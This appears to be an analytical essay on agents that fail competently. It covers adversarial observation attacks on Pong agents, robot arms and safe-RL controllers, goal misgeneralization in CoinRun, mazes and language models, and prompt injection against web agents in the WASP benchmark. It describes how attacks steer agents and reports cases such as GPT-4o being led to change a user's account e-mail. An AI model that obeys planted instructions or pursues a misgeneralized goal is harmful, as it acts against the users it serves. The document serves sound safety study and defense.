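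The falsehood must also resemble something the system is built or trained to handle. Ships often meet currents, and a track-keeping controller is designed to correct for them. A lane detector has to handle worn markings. For a model that can read, the meaning of a sign matters more than its appearance. In Burbano and colleagues' police-car test, well-chosen words in plain colours fooled GPT-4o in 87 per cent of cases, while badly chosen words in carefully optimised colours never did. A false description of the setting can mislead a language-model agent in the same way, as with Claude models told that the real internet was a simulation.

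Both conditions can arise without an attacker. In 1995, the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to estimating position from the compass and the speed through the water, which produced a smooth, plausible track that ignored the ship's sideways drift. Neither the crew nor the autopilot detected the change. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the ship was 31 kilometres off course by the time it approached Nantucket, where it ran aground. A sensor that errs steadily in one direction can be much more dangerous than a noisy one.

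The need for coherence also limits an attacker. After the yacht test, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the recorded data through a detector that compared the GPS position with one estimated from the ship's heading and speed. The slow drift took the ship more than 200 metres off without triggering the detector. The faster drift was too strong to pass for a current. In four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the checks, the detector caught it before the ship was 700 metres off. The ship's speed sensor was broken, so they assumed a constant speed. Their calculations suggest that the worst attack would usually go unnoticed where the safe margin is 400 metres or less, but almost never where it is 7 kilometres or more.

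A check helps only if it doesn't rely on the same false input. A second GPS receiver would report the same false position as the first. Crews can compare the coastline on radar with the chart, but only near land, and the two often match so poorly that crews don't rely on the comparison. In the Tesla test, the car steered by its camera's lane recognition alone. Keen Lab argues that the car could have ignored the false lane if it had detected that the lane led into oncoming traffic.

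## Pong agents steered to a goal the attacker chose

Making an agent reach a particular goal is harder than making it lose, because a chosen goal usually takes a long series of suitable actions. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, solved this by training a second neural network to alter what the agent observes. In their example, an attacker tampers with the sensor of a self-driving vehicle that should carry goods from a seaport to a sorting centre, so that it delivers them to the attacker's property instead. Their experiments used the Atari game Pong.

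### Two networks trained as one

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other. Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight agents that already played it very well. OpenAI had published three of them, trained on 200 million frames of play, and the researchers had trained the other five themselves on 80 million frames each. The attack earned a point whenever the ball reached the middle fifth of the opponent's line, even if the opponent was there to return it, so its goal was different from winning the game.

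The agent's network, f, receives the four most recent images, x, estimates how much future reward each of six joystick actions would bring, and plays the best one. The second network, g, receives the same images first and calculates a small change to them. The agent therefore acts on

f(x + g(x))

Tretschk and colleagues treated this whole expression as a single agent and trained it to play Pong for the new reward by trial and error. They trained it in almost the same way as the victims, but froze f so that only g changed. After each move, the training algorithm compared the combined agent's estimate of future reward with an estimate based on the next position, then worked backwards through f to find how g should change. This way of training the adversary relies on Zhang and colleagues' observation that a fixed policy and a fixed adversary merge into one policy.

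Tretschk and colleagues kept the altered images close to the real ones by limiting the overall size of the change. If spread evenly across the image, the largest change allowed in the main experiment would shift each pixel by about 1.7 per cent of the range from black to white, well above what Huang and colleagues' untargeted attacks often needed. Tretschk and colleagues say the changes are visible but would not interfere with a human player.

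### As good as agents trained for the new goal

Without interference, the eight victims hit the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames, as a by-product of trying to win. Tretschk and colleagues also trained five new agents from scratch for the centre goal alone. These agents hit the centre far more often but were poor at winning, which confirms that the two goals require different play. The attacked victims hit the centre as often as the new agents did. They would therefore score about 1 on the other-goal test, even if zero were set at the victims' normal play instead of random play.

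Tretschk and colleagues tested only one reward, although they write of imposing an "arbitrary" one. It rewarded something close to what the victims could already do, since an agent has to return the ball before it can aim it, and all eight had mastered returning it.

Tretschk and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, adapted from earlier work by Behzadan and Munir. One of the new agents, trained for the centre goal, watched the game and chose an action. The attacker then used the fast gradient sign method, the formula behind the untargeted Atari attacks, to push the victim towards that action. The five agents with shorter training took the chosen action 86 to 95 per cent of the time and hit the centre about as often as they did under the second network's attack. OpenAI's three agents took the chosen action only 49 to 61 per cent of the time and hit the centre much less often. The researchers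 suspect that longer training and a different schedule of random exploration had made those three more robust. The second network still steered them successfully, possibly because it had trained together with its victim.

### Robot arms that do the opposite of their task

A slightly earlier paper, Lin, Hong and colleagues' *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), described an "enchanting" attack that lures an agent to a chosen state. The attacker uses a generative model to plan a sequence of actions towards that state, as Zhang and colleagues note, and then alters the observations so that the agent takes those actions. According to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), the attacker adjusts the sequence after every step. Agents reached the chosen state more than 70 per cent of the time. Tretschk and colleagues'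 method is more flexible, because a reward can describe either a target state or something to do repeatedly, such as hitting the centre.

Later work moved from Pong to simulated robot arms and to goals much further from the victim's own. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked arms that had each learned one task, such as opening a window or locking a door. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the arm do the reverse, such as closing a window instead of opening it. In the other, the attacker tried to make it move an object to a place far from the intended one. Across eight tasks in each set, the attack succeeded between 72.5 and 99 per cent of the time. Random changes to the observations succeeded at most 5.5 per cent of the time, and on most tasks never worked.

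Bai and colleagues train a separate "intention policy" to perform the attacker's task without involving the victim. A second network then learns to alter the victim's observations until the victim's actions resemble those of the intention policy. A third component gives more weight to the situations that matter most for success. The attacker doesn't have to write down a reward for the new task, because the intention policy learns from pairs of short recordings, each labelled to show which recording is better. In the main experiments, a program with access to the true reward supplied these labels, although Bai and colleagues present the method as steering by human preferences. Success also varied considerably, averaging 72.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 40 for an arm that had to misplace an object in the window-closing task.

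### Whose competence it is

It is doubtful that the Pong agents themselves were competent at hitting the centre, because the second network did all the learning and supplied a correction for every image. On this view, they were more like remote-controlled arms than agents with a new goal.

The mathematics of Bai and colleagues supports this view. They prove that, once the victim is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's actions are the false observations. If the true state is s and the attacker shows the victim ŝ, the probability of arriving in state s′ is

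P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a)

For each action a, the formula multiplies the probability that the victim takes a when shown ŝ by the probability that a leads from the true state to s′, then sums these products. The victim's policy π appears only as a fixed mechanism between the attacker's signal and the movement, as the motors of a real arm would. The attacker can learn to operate this mechanism even if the victim has no skill at the attacker's task.

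Bai and colleagues also measured what happens without the intention policy. Success then fell steeply in all four tasks they tried:

| Arm's original task | Attacker's aim | With intention policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Misplace the object | 99.1% | 21.7% |
| Close a drawer | Misplace the object | 80.9% | 8.0% |
| Open a tap | Opposite task | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| Close a tap | Opposite task | 95.1% | 13.0% |

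They attribute the drop to a mismatch in the training data. An attacker who learns only from the manipulated victim's actions rarely sees the desired behaviour. This also means the victim seldom discovered the new task by itself, so somebody else had to supply the skill.

The simpler Pong attack is an even clearer case of remote control. A separate agent that was already good at hitting the centre chose every action, and the attacker only tried to make the victim carry it out. This worked about as well as the second network on the five agents with shorter training, so their own knowledge of Pong wasn't needed to explain the result. OpenAI's agents are harder to judge. The second network may have succeeded with them by leaving them alone whenever their own choice served the attacker's goal and interfering only at important moments, in which case their skill did contribute. Or it may just have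 found more effective changes to the images. Training a second network to attack a frozen agent that had never learned Pong could help settle the question. If that agent hit the centre as often, the victim's skill would be unnecessary, but Tretschk and colleagues report no such experiment.

A victim's skill can even hinder the attacker when the victim's observations are accurate. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, altered a simulated robot's actions but not its observations. They point out that a trained policy contains information about the best actions for its own goal, but not for the attacker's. It also tends to correct for each altered action at the next step. In the easier of their two navigation tasks, their better attack took the robot to the attacker's target about 11 times per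 episode, and the robot reached its own target less than once. In the other task, a simulated car reached the attacker's target about 5.5 times and its own about 4.7 times. Lee and colleagues argue that an ideal attack on observations would meet no such resistance, because the victim wouldn't observe that anything had gone wrong.

One reply to the remote-control view is that the resulting behaviour is skilled, and the definition of competent failure does not depend on where the skill came from. The ball reaches the centre as often as it would if the agent had learned to send it there, and the owner of the diverted goods loses them either way. This reply seems right for estimating harm.

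The Pong result doesn't help predict what an agent would do on its own with a false picture of the world. The yacht's controller steered the ship to the wrong line itself, whereas the attacker had to keep correcting the Pong agents. If the corrections stopped, the agents' next four images would be clean, and they would play to win again because their networks hadn't changed. They belong with the steered robot in the warehouse example. The attacker and victim together are competent at the new goal, but the experiments give little reason to think the victim alone is.

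### High scores with the safety limits broken

An attacker may instead want the agent to keep doing its task but do it dangerously. Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent with a reward for the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour such as speeding. The agent learns to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. This limit often reduces the reward, since a car that must stay under a certain speed covers less ground. An attacker who gets the agent to ignore the cost limit can therefore raise the cost without lowering the reward.

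Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on teams of agents. One of their tasks was a simulated exercise in dexterous manipulation, shared among six agents. The attack altered the observations of up to three of them, chosen at random, and took account of how the others might compensate. In one version, it picked the actions that the team's own critic rated highly. With three agents under attack, Zhu and colleagues obtained these averages for four training methods:

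| Training method | Reward, normal | Reward, attacked | Safety cost, normal | Safety cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 567.2 | 66.1 | 122.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 653.1 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 660.5 | 7.2 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 586.4 | 26.9 | 50.1 |

The gains in reward are smaller than the standard deviations Zhu and colleagues report, so it is safer to conclude only that the reward did not fall. The cost rose under all four methods. In a separate running task, random noise and an attack that pushed the agents' actions as far as possible from normal often made the reward collapse once they affected more agents, much as untargeted attacks did in the Atari games.

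This counts as competent failure because the agents were supposed to do the task within the limits, and they did it well but broke the limits. These agents also supplied more of the competence themselves than the Pong agents did. They had already learned the task, and even the attacker's estimate of which actions would earn a high reward came from the agents' own critic.

The violations were milder in driving. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated car whose safety cost was the number of steps it spent above 10 kilometres per hour. The average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 in episodes of up to 1,001 steps, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. A simulated drone broke its limits much more often, with a cost of about 256 in episodes of at most 300 steps,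 but its reward was also about 15 per cent below normal.

Fan and colleagues then tried the attack on a small real robot driving round an indoor track. Under attack, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random changes of the same size. Leaving the track ended the run and incurred a penalty, so the robot failed at both its task and staying safe. This looks more like incompetent failure than like the simulated car's skilful speeding.

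An operator who watches only the task score would miss attacks that preserve it. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the system's predicted safety cost with the actual cost, and treating a normal reward with a rising cost as a warning. Fan and colleagues tested another defense, training controllers to respond similarly to similar observations. In one driving task, the best of these controllers reduced the average cost under attack from 96.8 to 0.8, but in the drone task this kind of training roughly halved the reward even without an attack.

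### What the attackers had to know

The attacks differ greatly in how much they require the attacker to know about the victim:

| Attack | Knowledge of the victim | What else the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tretschk and colleagues | Its complete network | The game it had trained on |
| Bai and colleagues | Its complete network, but not its training reward | The simulator and 1,000 to 9,000 labelled comparisons |
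| Zhu and colleagues | Every agent's policy and the critics | The true state of the whole environment |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour | A matching environment to practise in, with the task's reward |

Keeping the network secret protects the victim less than the first three rows suggest. Anyone could download three of the Pong victims. Fan and colleagues didn't need the victim's network, because they trained a stand-in for it on recordings. Recordings of a different controller doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the controller under attack, and they warn that demonstrations released to support research on safe learning can also help an attacker. Tretschk and colleagues' attacker would have to retrain after an update to the victim, but they note that operators don't update such systems continually.

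The need for access to live observations is a more serious obstacle. All four attackers could alter the victim's input at every step while it was running. Even on the real robot, Fan and colleagues changed the numbers that the software had extracted from the camera image rather than trying to fool the camera itself. They assumed that an intruder had already broken into that part of the system. An intruder with that much access might find it easier to send the motors false commands, unless tampering there would be easier to detect.

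Steered failure is likely to be rare outside the laboratory because an attacker has to want a particular outcome, rehearse it in a copy of the victim's environment and stay connected while the victim acts. Accidental faults are unlikely to produce it, since the random changes in Bai and colleagues' tests almost never moved an arm to the attacker's goal. Agents that read text are more exposed, because an attacker can write the goal into that text and leave the agent to work out the actions.

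## CoinRun agents that learned the wrong goal

The attackers in the Pong and robot-arm experiments had to keep falsifying the agent's observations while it acted. An agent can also fail competently with accurate observations and no attacker, if training taught it the wrong goal. The best-known example, from a paper first posted in 2021, uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles.

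Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. Layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agents could reach it reliably, the researchers moved it to random reachable places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

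The reward was correct throughout. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, an agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. But in training, running to the right-hand end earned just as much, so the reward did not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues call such a substitute goal a proxy, and they expect agents to learn one when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. An older name for this failure, used by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is objective robustness failure.

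### What the agents had learned

Langosco and colleagues give the failure rates only as a graph, but they describe the trend. Agents pursued the coin far more reliably in the test when it had been placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, and larger shares helped further. They classed agents that died or got stuck as failures of capability and counted them separately.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agents would miss an invisible coin, and found that they missed the real coin less often, even when training had always put it at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. So the coin influenced the agents weakly at most in the first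 experiment and hardly at all in the second. The DeepMind team also found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere in the test levels.

The end of a level is both the furthest point to the right and the place with a wall, so the agents could have learned either moving right or reaching the wall as a proxy. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so its proxy was moving right. The critic's estimates of future reward, however, were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

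### Mazes, keys and chests

The same thing happened in a maze where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. In training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to that corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

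In a second maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random. In the test, the maze held a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. If the designers wanted it to find lines, it learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

In the third variant, keys and chests, the proxy goal of collecting keys is itself useful. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it was distracted by the icons of keys it already held, which the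 game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the level trying to collect them with a chest still unopened.

### Skill at the intended goal

Langosco and colleagues say an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new setting but still acts in a goal-directed way. The DeepMind team's definition requires the agent's behaviour to fit some other goal instead of the intended one, and adds that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, with a little tuning if necessary.

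The extra condition excludes agents that only appear to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it could not recognise one in the middle of a level, and teaching it to do so took as long as training a new agent. It would take the same path as an agent with the wrong goal, but the DeepMind team would call this a failure of capability. The real CoinRun agents probably meet the condition, since reaching a coin halfway through a level takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end. But the evidence is indirect, because in the experiments with moved coins, researchers trained new agents instead of measuring how quickly an existing one could change.

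The DeepMind team also produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first, and in training it usually had a partner that visited them in the correct order. At test time the team paired it with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent moved skilfully around the obstacles and followed the anti-expert, losing points as it went. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect that the order was wrong. When the team instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

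In this experiment, the false observation caused incompetent failure and the true one caused competent failure, the opposite of what the yacht example might suggest. The upside-down view was consistent from one moment to the next, but it resembled nothing in the agent's training. The competent failure was also worse, because following the anti-expert led to a heavily negative score, whereas an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1.

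### True observation, wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization and an observation attack can produce identical behaviour. A CoinRun agent that has learned the intended goal would still run past the real coin if an attacker erased that coin from its image and painted another at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues' agents also ran past the coin, but their observations were accurate and they had learned the wrong goal. Similarly, someone who watched Bai and colleagues' window-opening arm close a window under attack might conclude that it had learned to close windows.

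Restoring the true observation usually distinguishes an agent that was given false observations from one that learned the wrong goal, as it did for the shifted-map and left-door robots in the warehouse. The attacked agent then turns towards the real coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents need further training to do so.

This test can miss a wrong goal that concerns the observations themselves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's instruments. The wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the agent's goal is to report the weather and it learns of the fault, it will estimate the wind from the other readings or from what is usual. An agent whose goal was to report the gauge's reading would keep answering that there was no wind.

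Both agents give the right answer when the gauge works and the wrong one when it is jammed without their knowledge. Repairing the gauge corrects both. An investigator can tell them apart only by telling them about the fault and leaving the gauge jammed. An agent that always had accurate observations in training may therefore have learned a goal about its readings instead of the world, and the difference may first show during an attack.

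### Leading a key collector astray

An attacker who knows which proxy an agent has learned can arrange a scene in which the proxy does harm. Take an invented level for the keys-and-chests agent. One chest is left, 20 steps away, and the agent already holds a key and has 500 steps left. Suppose it collects every key in the maze before it opens the chest, and that each spare key takes it 20 steps. With k spare keys, it opens the chest after

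20k + 20 steps

An agent that had learned to open chests would need 20 steps regardless of the number of keys. The key collector needs 220 steps with 10 spare keys and would need 520 with 25, so it runs out of time. The attacker has only put real keys in the maze, so every observation is true and inspecting the agent's inputs would reveal no fault.

A false observation would take less effort. The attacker could draw one key in a walled-off part of the maze. The agent can never pick up this key, so it never disappears, and the agent may spend all 500 steps trying to reach it. Even without an attacker, the icons of collected keys had much the same effect on the real agent.

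| Change made by the attacker | Agent that learned to open chests | Agent that learned to collect keys |
|---|---|---|
| 25 spare keys, all real | Opens the chest after 20 steps | Runs out of time collecting keys |
| One false key, out of reach | Opens the chest after 20 steps | Keeps trying to reach the false key |
| One false chest, nearer than the real one | Goes to the false chest first | Collects any spare keys first |

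These are predictions, but they suggest that the false observations that mislead an agent are evidence of its goal. They also show why an attack that exploits a proxy goal is hard to diagnose. If the false key disappears and no spare keys are left, the key collector opens the chest and appears to be fixed. It will fail again in the next level with spare keys, so its operator has to correct both the image and the training.

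Placing real keys also requires much less of the attacker than steering the Pong agents did. The attacker only needs to know the proxy, which they could learn by watching the agent in a few unusual levels. They don't need a copy of the network or access to live observations.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attacks an agent through a goal it is known to have misgeneralized. The DeepMind team's anti-expert comes closest, because an agent that follows this partner takes the worst possible route. But the team used it to reveal the wrong goal and did not search for the most damaging partner, as an attacker would.

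### Whether the agents learned a goal at all

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and none had caused harm in the real world. The DeepMind team concedes that it designed many of its examples to display the effect, so those examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

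Hadshar also doubts that the examples show agents learning the wrong goal, because researchers can observe what an agent does but not what goal it has learned, if any. Victoria Krakovna, of the DeepMind team, told AI Impacts in an interview for the review that a system might just be following "the wrong heuristic". A CoinRun agent that had only learned a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles would also have run through the permeable wall.

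The best reply is Hadshar's, that the inner workings may not matter, because a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. The maze supports this reply better than CoinRun does. Its layout changes from level to level, so a mouse with only a habit of moving up and right would often reach a dead end. An observer who assumes that the trained mouse is heading for the corner can predict its route through a maze it has never seen.

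Hadshar also objects that wrong goals often come with a loss of capability. One image classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The DeepMind team interprets the classifier as having the goal of detecting rulers. Hadshar points out that a classifier with that goal also fails to predict malignancy competently, and argues that developers are unlikely to deploy systems with very wrong goals because such systems will perform badly.

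Requiring capability at the intended goal settles such cases in principle. If a little extra training made the classifier good at judging lesions without rulers, it already had the skill and was using it for the wrong purpose. Without that test, it is unclear whether the classifier had the skill. The argument about deployment is weaker, because poor performance reveals a wrong goal only in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues' agents, for example, would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level.

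### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so its average loss is at most α. Training in practice stops within some margin, ε, of the best possible score. If

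α ≤ ε

then the agent with the wrong goal is good enough for training to stop.

A proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the highest possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent earns. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner. An algorithm that selects high-regret levels will therefore present these levels more often, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

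Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple mazes. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in versions of the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests tasks, and about 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun therefore wouldn't be enough in every task. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal with 1 per cent in the corner maze. Those trained with the strongest did so in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

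That method had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible only in simple mazes. A more practical version used the best result the agent had ever achieved in the level. In keys and chests, one method that relied on this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there and passed over the levels the agent most needed to train on.

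This training selects the same levels that an attacker would use to exploit a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the levels it could have trained on. That includes a mix chosen by an attacker, so ideal training of this kind would protect the key collector against spare keys. But the theorem assumes that the agent observes the level accurately, so it does not cover the false key. A version for agents with incomplete observations gives a weaker guarantee.

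*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) investigates a different remedy, letting a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent must first notice that a situation is unfamiliar, which may be hard in a maze where the keys are ordinary but more numerous than usual.

### Language models with ambiguous training

A language model can pick up a wrong goal from its prompt alone. The DeepMind team gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, by asking the user for their values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

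More serious cases can occur even when the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's judgements. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, so predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's opinion earn the same reward. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. They prove that no method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a model that predicts the truth. The proof does not establish how likely a model is to learn the wrong goal.

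Experiments with language-model agents are harder to interpret. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that extra training on harmless programming tasks raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on one agent benchmark by 33 per cent. On a test of harmful tasks, the success rate rose by 28 per cent and refusals fell by 17 per cent. The paper does not describe these results as goal misgeneralization, but they fit the pattern. If every training task is harmless, a model that does whatever it is asked performs as well in training as one that complies only when no harm results. The extra training may instead have weakened the model's earlier tendency to refuse, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

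An agent may also have a mixture of goals. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, asked language-model agents to state their goal at the end of a simulation in which they managed investments. When a switch of goals was the only pressure on them, agents that had drifted nearly always named a combination, such as high profits and low emissions. The stated goals may not match what the agents did, and the drift occurred during the task instead of in training. But an agent that did pursue a mixture could get a middling score on every goal an investigator tested, and so look less competent than it was.

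*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, warns that training on feedback may reward answers that only look correct, and that even a small error in the learned goal can affect many actions over a long task. It cites evidence, mostly from mathematics, that checking each step of a model's reasoning exposes local errors, but no evidence that these checks detect an agent with the wrong overall goal. Tests that attack the agent do not check for a wrong goal either. AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, measures whether planted instructions change what an agent does or cause a security breach, which the review calls a narrower question.

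## Web agents that read planted instructions

Web agents, which operate a browser for a user, read a lot of text written by strangers, and one planted message can be enough to misdirect them. The agent receives a page as text or as a screenshot, chooses what to click or type, and then receives the resulting page.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the agent's choice at step t as

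aₜ = A(x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

where x is the user's request, each o is a page the agent has observed and each earlier a is an action it took. An attacker who writes a product review or a forum comment changes one of the pages and leaves both the request and the agent A alone. Prompt injection of this kind is therefore an observation attack, as a false GPS signal is. It works because the request and the pages reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no reliable way to treat only the request as an order.

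### A new task as well as a new picture

A false fact can affect an agent's behavior only through the goal the agent already has. For example, the false landing sign worked only because the drone was looking for a safe roof. With a planted instruction, the attacker can specify an action unrelated to the user's request.

Many injections combine a false claim with a new task. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which GPT-4o had to upvote a forum post. Planted text claimed that the voting function had moved, and the model followed the link provided. This was a false-belief failure, because the step was sensible for an agent that believed the claim. The link led to the user's account settings and carried an instruction to change the account's e-mail address. The model then described this change as its objective, made it, saved it and stopped.

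The attacker in that run wrote the text in advance and did not intervene again. GPT-4o used its own skill to find the right field and the button to save the change. By the steering test, the run is closer to the warehouse robot with the shifted map than to the one whose attacker kept correcting its course.

A page can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Wang and colleagues had an agent choose between three packs of Diet Pepsi. It normally chose the 12-pack in 70 per cent of trials and the 15-pack in 10 per cent. When they added false promotional claims to the image of the 15-pack and changed nothing else on the page, the agent chose that pack in 77 per cent. When the page also showed a low rating for the 15-pack, the share fell to 23 per cent, still more than twice the original. The experiment was small. The agent was doing its assigned task throughout, and only its information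 about the products was false. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) treats deception of web agents as a form of social engineering, the term for tricking people into unsafe actions, and proposes a supervising program that checks for consistency.

### How WASP measures a hijacking

For the WASP benchmark, researchers at Meta ran working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and a Reddit-like forum on their own servers, so that agents could take damaging actions without harming anyone. In each run, the user wants something simple, such as a comment on a post. The attacker has one of 21 other goals, which include deleting the user's project and adding an outsider as its owner. The researchers test each goal with two user tasks and two forms of planted text, which makes 84 runs per agent.

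Evtimov and colleagues limit the attacker to what an ordinary member of the site could do. The attacker can open an issue or write a post or comment, but can't change the page layout, create pop-ups, edit other people's comments or access the agent's inner workings. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows what the user asked for, which is a considerable advantage.

The benchmark has two measures of success for the attacker. For the first, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the planted text diverted it from the user's task. For the second, a program checks the final state of the site, for example whether the project has gone. The April 2025 version contains these results, from which the number of runs and the last column follow by arithmetic:

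| Model | Diverted from the user's task | Attacker's goal achieved | Achieved, as a share of diverted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% (72 runs) | 16.7% (14 runs) | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% (42 runs) | 3.6% (3 runs) | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 51.2% (43 runs) | 2.4% (2 runs) | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% (28 runs) | 2.4% (2 runs) | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% (19 runs) | 1.2% (1 run) | 5% |

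The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year gives the same upper figure for partial success, 86 per cent. Later papers do not always distinguish partial success from achieving the attacker's goal. *When Bots Take the Bait* cites WASP's range of 16 to 86 per cent as "attack success rates", although that is the range for diversion and attackers achieved their goal far less often.

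The rows of the table are not fully comparable. Four of the models had a warning in their prompt against obeying instructions on web pages, and o1 did not. OpenAI had instead trained o1 to give text from tools, including web pages, less authority than the user's request. Without the warning, the planted text diverted the GPT-4o agent in 42.9 per cent of runs, nearly twice as often as with it. GPT-4o-mini is a fairer comparison with o1, because Evtimov and colleagues also tested it with the same kind of training and in the same software as o1. The planted text diverted GPT-4o-mini in 45 runs, but the model achieved the attacker's goal in none of them.

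### What the completion ratio can show

The last column splits the attacker's chance of success into two parts:

chance of success = chance of diversion × chance of finishing once diverted

It is useful to measure how often an agent is diverted separately from how often it then finishes the attacker's task, because the two rates call for different remedies and could change in opposite directions. Suppose a future agent were diverted in 43 per cent of runs, half as often as o1, but finished the attacker's task in 60 per cent of those runs. The attacker would then succeed in about 26 per cent of all runs, compared with 17 per cent for o1.

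The ratios are rough because, for every model except o1, they rest on one to three successful attacks each. A second success against GPT-4o would have doubled its ratio. The gap between o1 and the other four models is large enough to take seriously, but the order among those four is not meaningful.

The ratio of completed attacks to diverted runs also depends on more than skill. In a second test of o1, Evtimov and colleagues moved the description of what the agent could do from one type of privileged message to another. Diverted runs fell from 72 to 49, while completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. The ratio therefore rose from 19 to 27 per cent, although the model was no better at using a browser. The change seems mainly to have removed diversions that would not have led to completed attacks anyway.

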